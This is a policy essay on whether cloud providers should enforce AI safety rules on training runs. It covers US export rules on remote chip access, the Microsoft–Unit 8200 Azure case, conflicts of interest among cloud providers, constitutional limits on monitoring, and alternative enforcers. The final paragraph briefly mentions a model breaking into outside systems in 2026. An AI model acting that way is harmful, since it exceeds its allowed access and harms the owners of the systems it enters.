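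Before November, Chinese companies could legally rent many chips that they couldn't buy without a licence. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The customer received only the results of a computation, and the machine stayed where it was.

The new rule leaves much of that reasoning in place. BIS still regulates the movement and use of chips, and has not declared that renting out computing power is an export. But a shipment of chips now needs a licence if the supplier knows that a data centre will rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold, even though the later rental might not count as an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has materially narrowed its earlier position without entirely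 overturning it.

This approach also gives BIS power over foreign providers. A KYC law for American cloud companies would do little about a Malaysian company with its own data centre, but BIS can reach that company through the American technology in its chips.

The rule leaves a gap inside the United States, however. BIS describes it as applying to data centres "wherever located", but a licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, so an American supplier can send chips to a data centre in Texas without one. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

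The early effects abroad seem considerable. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that NVIDIA told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put related loans on hold. The reports are from the rule's first two weeks, when companies were still working out what it meant, so they don't show how much computing power Chinese companies will lose in the long run. A duty to check cloud customers does nothing about smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China.

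### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close the gap for data centres in the United States by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted chips even when no chip crosses a border or changes hands. BIS would then no longer need to design its controls around the 2009 opinion.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl, but it had not become law by early December. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* in mid-November that it or something similar was likely to move forward. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming legislation. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

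If the bill passes, it would help shut out rivals. But it concerns access by foreign persons, so it wouldn't give BIS a reason to examine an American company's training run.

### Rules in Europe, Britain and China

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The cloud provider has no duty to report the run or check the developer's figure. European cybersecurity law requires cloud providers to protect their own systems and report serious incidents. Britain has similar security rules for cloud providers and has so far relied on voluntary arrangements for frontier AI.

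China has something closer to a general KYC rule. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires cloud providers to obtain each customer's real identity and refuse service to anyone who won't provide it. The law applies to domestic customers, however little computing power they buy. But its purpose is to make fraudsters traceable, and it doesn't require providers to find out what a customer is training or whether the model could be dangerous.

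### Must a provider check a domestic developer's training run?

No law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to require this. Suppose an American start-up with American owners rents 50,000 H100s in Texas for six months. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The provider must make sure it isn't dealing with anyone under US sanctions. The November rule doesn't apply, because the chips stay in the United States and the start-up has no parent company in a listed country.

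The provider would probably still ask questions before signing a contract of that size, if only to make sure that the start-up could pay, and it might learn that the start-up planned to train a frontier model. But it would have no legal duty to tell the government, to ask about safety tests or to refuse the order if none had been done. SB 53 wouldn't change that. It requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, and it doesn't require the provider to check that one exists.

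## Should cloud providers enforce safety rules?

No law requires a cloud provider to check domestic training runs, but a provider can already stop one by suspending or closing the account of a customer that breaks its acceptable-use policy. This policy is part of the contract and lists what customers may not do with the provider's machines. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, quotes two such policies. Amazon's bans illegal activity, violating other people's rights, and encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm, and it lets the company investigate suspected breaches. Google's bans illegal activity and distributing viruses, among other things.

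These rules cover harm that a customer does with rented machines. A developer that trained a very capable model without testing it, or protected its weights badly, would not clearly break any of them. Providers could enforce rules on testing and security only if they wrote them into their contracts or a government made them law.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

The best-documented recent use of this power against a major customer concerned surveillance rather than AI development. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that Israel's military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance. According to SecurityWeek, which carried the story, internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit. After interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had found no evidence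 that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September it told employees that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

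In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft did not open the ministry's files, because it promises customers that it won't in this kind of investigation. In May it had said it couldn't see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

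Microsoft therefore cut off the services without confirming what the files contained, which The Decoder lists among the questions the final report left open. Microsoft's evidence may be enough for a company deciding whom to sell to, especially as it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but it would be weak support for a legal penalty.

The case is less encouraging about providers' ability to detect violations. Microsoft's data already linked the subscriptions to the unit, yet its first review found no breach. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't see under its privacy commitments. Senior executives also worried that some employees in Israel had concealed information from the first review, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

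The shut-off also came late. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to another article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre site. The unit probably kept the data, though it lost a supplier and some AI tools.

Microsoft said in June 2026 that the review was complete, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged and announced stricter checks before national-security contracts, closer attention to how the company manages security clearances in some countries, regular policy reviews, more guidance for staff and a new channel for employees to raise concerns. Microsoft evidently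 expects to learn more from contract reviews and its own employees than from inspecting what customers store.

### Why providers would make effective enforcers

Much of the case for having cloud providers enforce safety rules is that a government can reach most rented frontier computing through just a few companies. A developer that one of them turns away may also struggle to find another. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US competition and consumer-protection agency, notes that developers in late 2023 waited months to rent AI chips from major clouds. Specialist providers have since added capacity, but few could quickly replace a whole training cluster.

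Providers also already know their customers, and some can see years ahead what a customer will need. According to the FTC, one provider wrote internally that its partnership with a developer was like a crystal ball for future infrastructure needs. A new regulator would need time and legal powers to get the same information.

The third advantage is that a provider can stop a dangerous training run while it is under way, whereas a fine might arrive months after it has finished. Moving a training run elsewhere would also be much harder for the customer than moving stored recordings was for Unit 8200. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that leaves may have to rewrite the software that controls those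 chips.

Cloud providers have less leverage over the largest developers today. Anthropic and OpenAI each use several providers, so a refusal by one to serve them would slow them down but probably not stop them. A joint refusal would be far more effective, but competing providers that agree to cut off a customer risk breaking competition law unless a government has ordered it.

Cutting off access can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Businesses that use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock could lose the service if Amazon closed Anthropic's whole account. A safety rule could avoid most of that harm by requiring the provider to suspend only the training run. The provider would still lose revenue, and perhaps much of the value of its shares in the developer, so its threat to suspend service is most believable when losing the customer would cost it little.

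### Conflicts of interest

The FTC's staff studied three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The agency ordered all five companies to hand over internal documents, which it received up to September 2024. The staff left out or disguised many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company did what.

At least one cloud provider had access to its partner's confidential sales and customer data, including weekly revenue trends. Providers also learn from their model platforms which models customers prefer, and at least one used that information in business decisions. This affects every developer that sells through such a platform, even those that have no partnership with the provider.

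The companies also agreed to share technology. More than one partnership gave the provider access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In an internal document, one company mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research.

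Formal control was more limited, and it varied between the partnerships. At least one provider's executives could advise the developer, and at least one provider received advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer couldn't release a new model through its own service before offering it on the provider's cloud. Microsoft held a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

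A cloud provider that both invests in AI developers and competes with them has reasons to enforce safety rules too leniently or too strictly. Google owns part of Anthropic and also sells Gemini. Halting Anthropic's training would reduce the value of Google's investment but help its own product. A small competitor that Google hasn't invested in would have more to fear from overly strict enforcement, because Google would lose little by turning it away. Safety checks could also give a provider a pretext to ask for technical details that it could use in its own models.

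The FTC's staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law and described no case of a provider using safety as an excuse to harm a rival. Two of the agency's commissioners dissented from parts of the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The evidence predates the 2026 contracts that spread Anthropic's and OpenAI's work over more hosts. Even so, the evidence comes from the companies' own files and shows that the conflict is real.

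Several safeguards could reduce the risk that a cloud provider's commercial interests affect how it enforces safety rules. The provider could keep its compliance staff apart from the teams that build its own AI models, and a regulator could hear urgent appeals from customers. Clear rules would help most. If the law bars large customers that haven't proved who owns them, the provider has little room to favour anyone. But if the provider must decide whether a model is too dangerous to train, its commercial interests could influence the decision, and an outsider would find that hard to prove.

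### The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

As OpenAI's cloud host, Microsoft once had a formal say over model releases through the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's October 2023 description of the board, which reviewed models above agreed capability levels before they were first released or used in other products. In principle, each company could look for dangers the other had missed.

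The board apparently failed to restrain Microsoft, the host, in an early case. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam summarises a New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft was supposed to be a check on the release, but it also had a product to improve. To stop Microsoft, the board would have needed some way to block the test, such as control over access to the model.

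It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. When Microsoft gave up its observer's seat in 2024, a spokesperson said the company would continue to receive information from OpenAI and mentioned regular meetings to improve collaboration on safety and security. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that OpenAI's new investors and partners had not changed the terms of their relationship (Microsoft, 2026), but they amended their agreement two months later. OpenAI has given its own oversight committee the power to stop a release over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*.

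### Privacy and the US Constitution

Enforcement also raises the question of how much customer data a provider may inspect. Lu argues that a US law forcing providers to inspect customers' encrypted data could violate two parts of the Constitution.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally restrict a private company, but it can apply if the company searches on the government's behalf. Lu compares cloud monitoring with the rules on child sexual abuse images. US law requires online platforms to report the images they find but doesn't require them to search. Several appeals courts have held that platforms that search voluntarily are not agents of the government.

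By the same reasoning, Lu thinks a law could require a provider to report a dangerous training run it already knows about. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on foreign customers took this approach. A law that required the provider to search training data would be much riskier. The provider could argue that it was enforcing its own acceptable-use policy, but Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the content of customers' training runs. A court might therefore doubt that a provider that started doing so when a new law required it was acting for its own reasons.

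Automated alarms create a further legal difficulty if a provider's software flags a training run and the government opens the customer's files before any employee has checked them. In cases about child sexual abuse images, two federal appeals courts held that officials went beyond the company's own search when they opened files that nobody at the company had viewed. Two other appeals courts allowed it. A provider could reduce the legal risk by having an employee check the files first, but that employee would then be reading the customer's data.

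The customer must also have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encrypting data supports that expectation, much as locking a briefcase does, and some lower courts have reasoned similarly about encrypted files and laptops. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, and the courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud.

Lu's other argument relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If code is a form of expression, a law that makes a provider write software to break its own encryption forces it to speak. This argument is more speculative, because a court could treat such software as a tool rather than a statement. The provider might be unable to comply anyway if the customer holds the keys and uses confidential computing.

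#### What about billing records and telemetry?

Lu's objections mostly do not apply to a scheme that uses only billing records and basic measurements. Lu thinks it is likely lawful to report objective figures, such as the amount of computing power and the length of a training run. One reason is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. A customer who rents 10,000 chips necessarily gives the provider that kind of information.

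A law requiring telemetry is harder to defend in court the more detailed the telemetry is. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's long-term records of where a customer has been, even though the company already holds them. Second-by-second power readings that reveal a model's design are closer to those records than a monthly bill is. A company's workload is less private than a person's movements, so a court might still allow the readings, but a law requiring only daily totals would be easier to defend.

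It also matters whether providers must report measurements, such as "this customer used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP", or judgements, such as "this customer is training a model that could help hackers". Lu accepts reports of measurements but sees constitutional problems with requiring judgements. The 2024 proposal came close to requiring judgements, because it covered models that could aid malicious hacking but didn't specify how anyone would establish that. A regulator would do better to get the size of a training run from the provider and the results of safety tests from the developer.

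None of this restricts a provider that acts on its own initiative. Microsoft could drop a customer under its contract without a judge's approval. Voluntary enforcement therefore avoids most of Lu's objections, but gives customers fewer protections. A start-up might get only an automated email, without the chance to respond that Israel's defence ministry had.

### Developers and models beyond a provider's reach

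Google, Meta and SpaceX train mainly on their own machines, so no outside provider can cut them off. Amazon and Microsoft both host other companies' models and develop their own, which they would have to check themselves.

Rules that applied only to rented machines would be unfair as well as incomplete, because Google could suspend Anthropic's training for breaking a rule that nobody outside Google enforced against Gemini. A law could extend the duties to anyone who operates a large cluster, as Egan and Heim suggested for identity checks. Google would then have to file the same reports about itself. Those reports would be useful to a regulator, but the regulator would still lack a second, independent account.

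Strict rules for cloud customers would give developers another reason to build their own data centres. Lawmakers could find it hard to distinguish those from cloud services. Under Anthropic Direct, for example, outside partners will run the sites for Anthropic. A law would have to specify which company must report and which must stop the machines if a regulator orders it.

Cloud providers have the least control over models whose weights are public. Once people have downloaded the weights, a provider can refuse to host the model, but it can't delete the copies. Someone with a suitable server could run a small model at home or in an office, where the supplier can't see what happens, as Microsoft said about its own software. A provider could still stop a misuser who rented thousands of chips to adapt a public model or run it on a large scale, but a patient misuser with modest needs could use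 their own server instead.

### Inspectors, auditors and chips

Governments could give some or all of the enforcement to someone else.

| Enforcer | Could it cover developers that own their data centres? | Could it stop a training run at once? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | No | Yes | Conflicts of interest and little view of the content |
| Government inspector | Yes, with legal authority | Only through whoever runs the machines | Needs expert staff, and the government has interests of its own |
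| Outside auditor | Yes, if the developer agrees or the law requires it | No | Depends on access that the audited company grants |
| Checks built into chips | Yes, on chips that have them | Possibly, if the chip can refuse to run | Not widely available, and the owner may tamper with them |

A government inspector has an advantage over a cloud provider because it can apply the same rules to Google and Anthropic and doesn't sell a competing model. But the government may want to use the models itself or have a quarrel with the developer. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, developers have good reason to want any power to halt their training to come with published criteria and quick access to a judge. The Fourth Amendment would also bind an inspector from the start, whereas it doesn't bind a provider acting for itself.

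Outside auditors are better placed to judge whether a developer's safety tests are any good. They can sign confidentiality agreements and employ specialists, and they don't need to work for the government. But the company they examine often chooses them and decides what they see. Covington & Burling's review for Microsoft had that limitation, because its investigators examined only Microsoft's business data and never opened the ministry's files. An auditor for an AI developer could do more if the law guaranteed access to models, test results and staff, but it would still have to persuade someone else to act on any problems it found.

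Checks built into chips are attractive because they would work in data centres that a developer owns, such as Google's, as well as in rented ones. But secure on-chip counters are still years away, and a company that owns its data centre would have the time and physical access to attack them. On-chip checks also share the main weakness of a provider's telemetry, which is that it can't reveal whether a model is dangerous.

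The most workable arrangement would probably divide enforcement among providers, auditors and a public inspector. Providers would report the size of large training runs and suspend them when ordered, auditors would examine the developer's safety tests, and the inspector would decide whether to order a suspension. This would use the provider's ability to act quickly without leaving the most difficult judgements to companies that compete with the developer. Self-hosting developers would have to submit the same reports and accept inspections to confirm them.

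In an emergency, a provider should be allowed to act without waiting for an official. If it notices traffic from a model that is breaking into outside systems, as happened in the summer of 2026, it could suspend the machines involved for a short fixed period, tell the developer and the inspector why, and then restore service unless the inspector extended the suspension. A false alarm would interrupt the developer's work for hours or days, and there would be a record if a provider raised false alarms mainly about its competitors.
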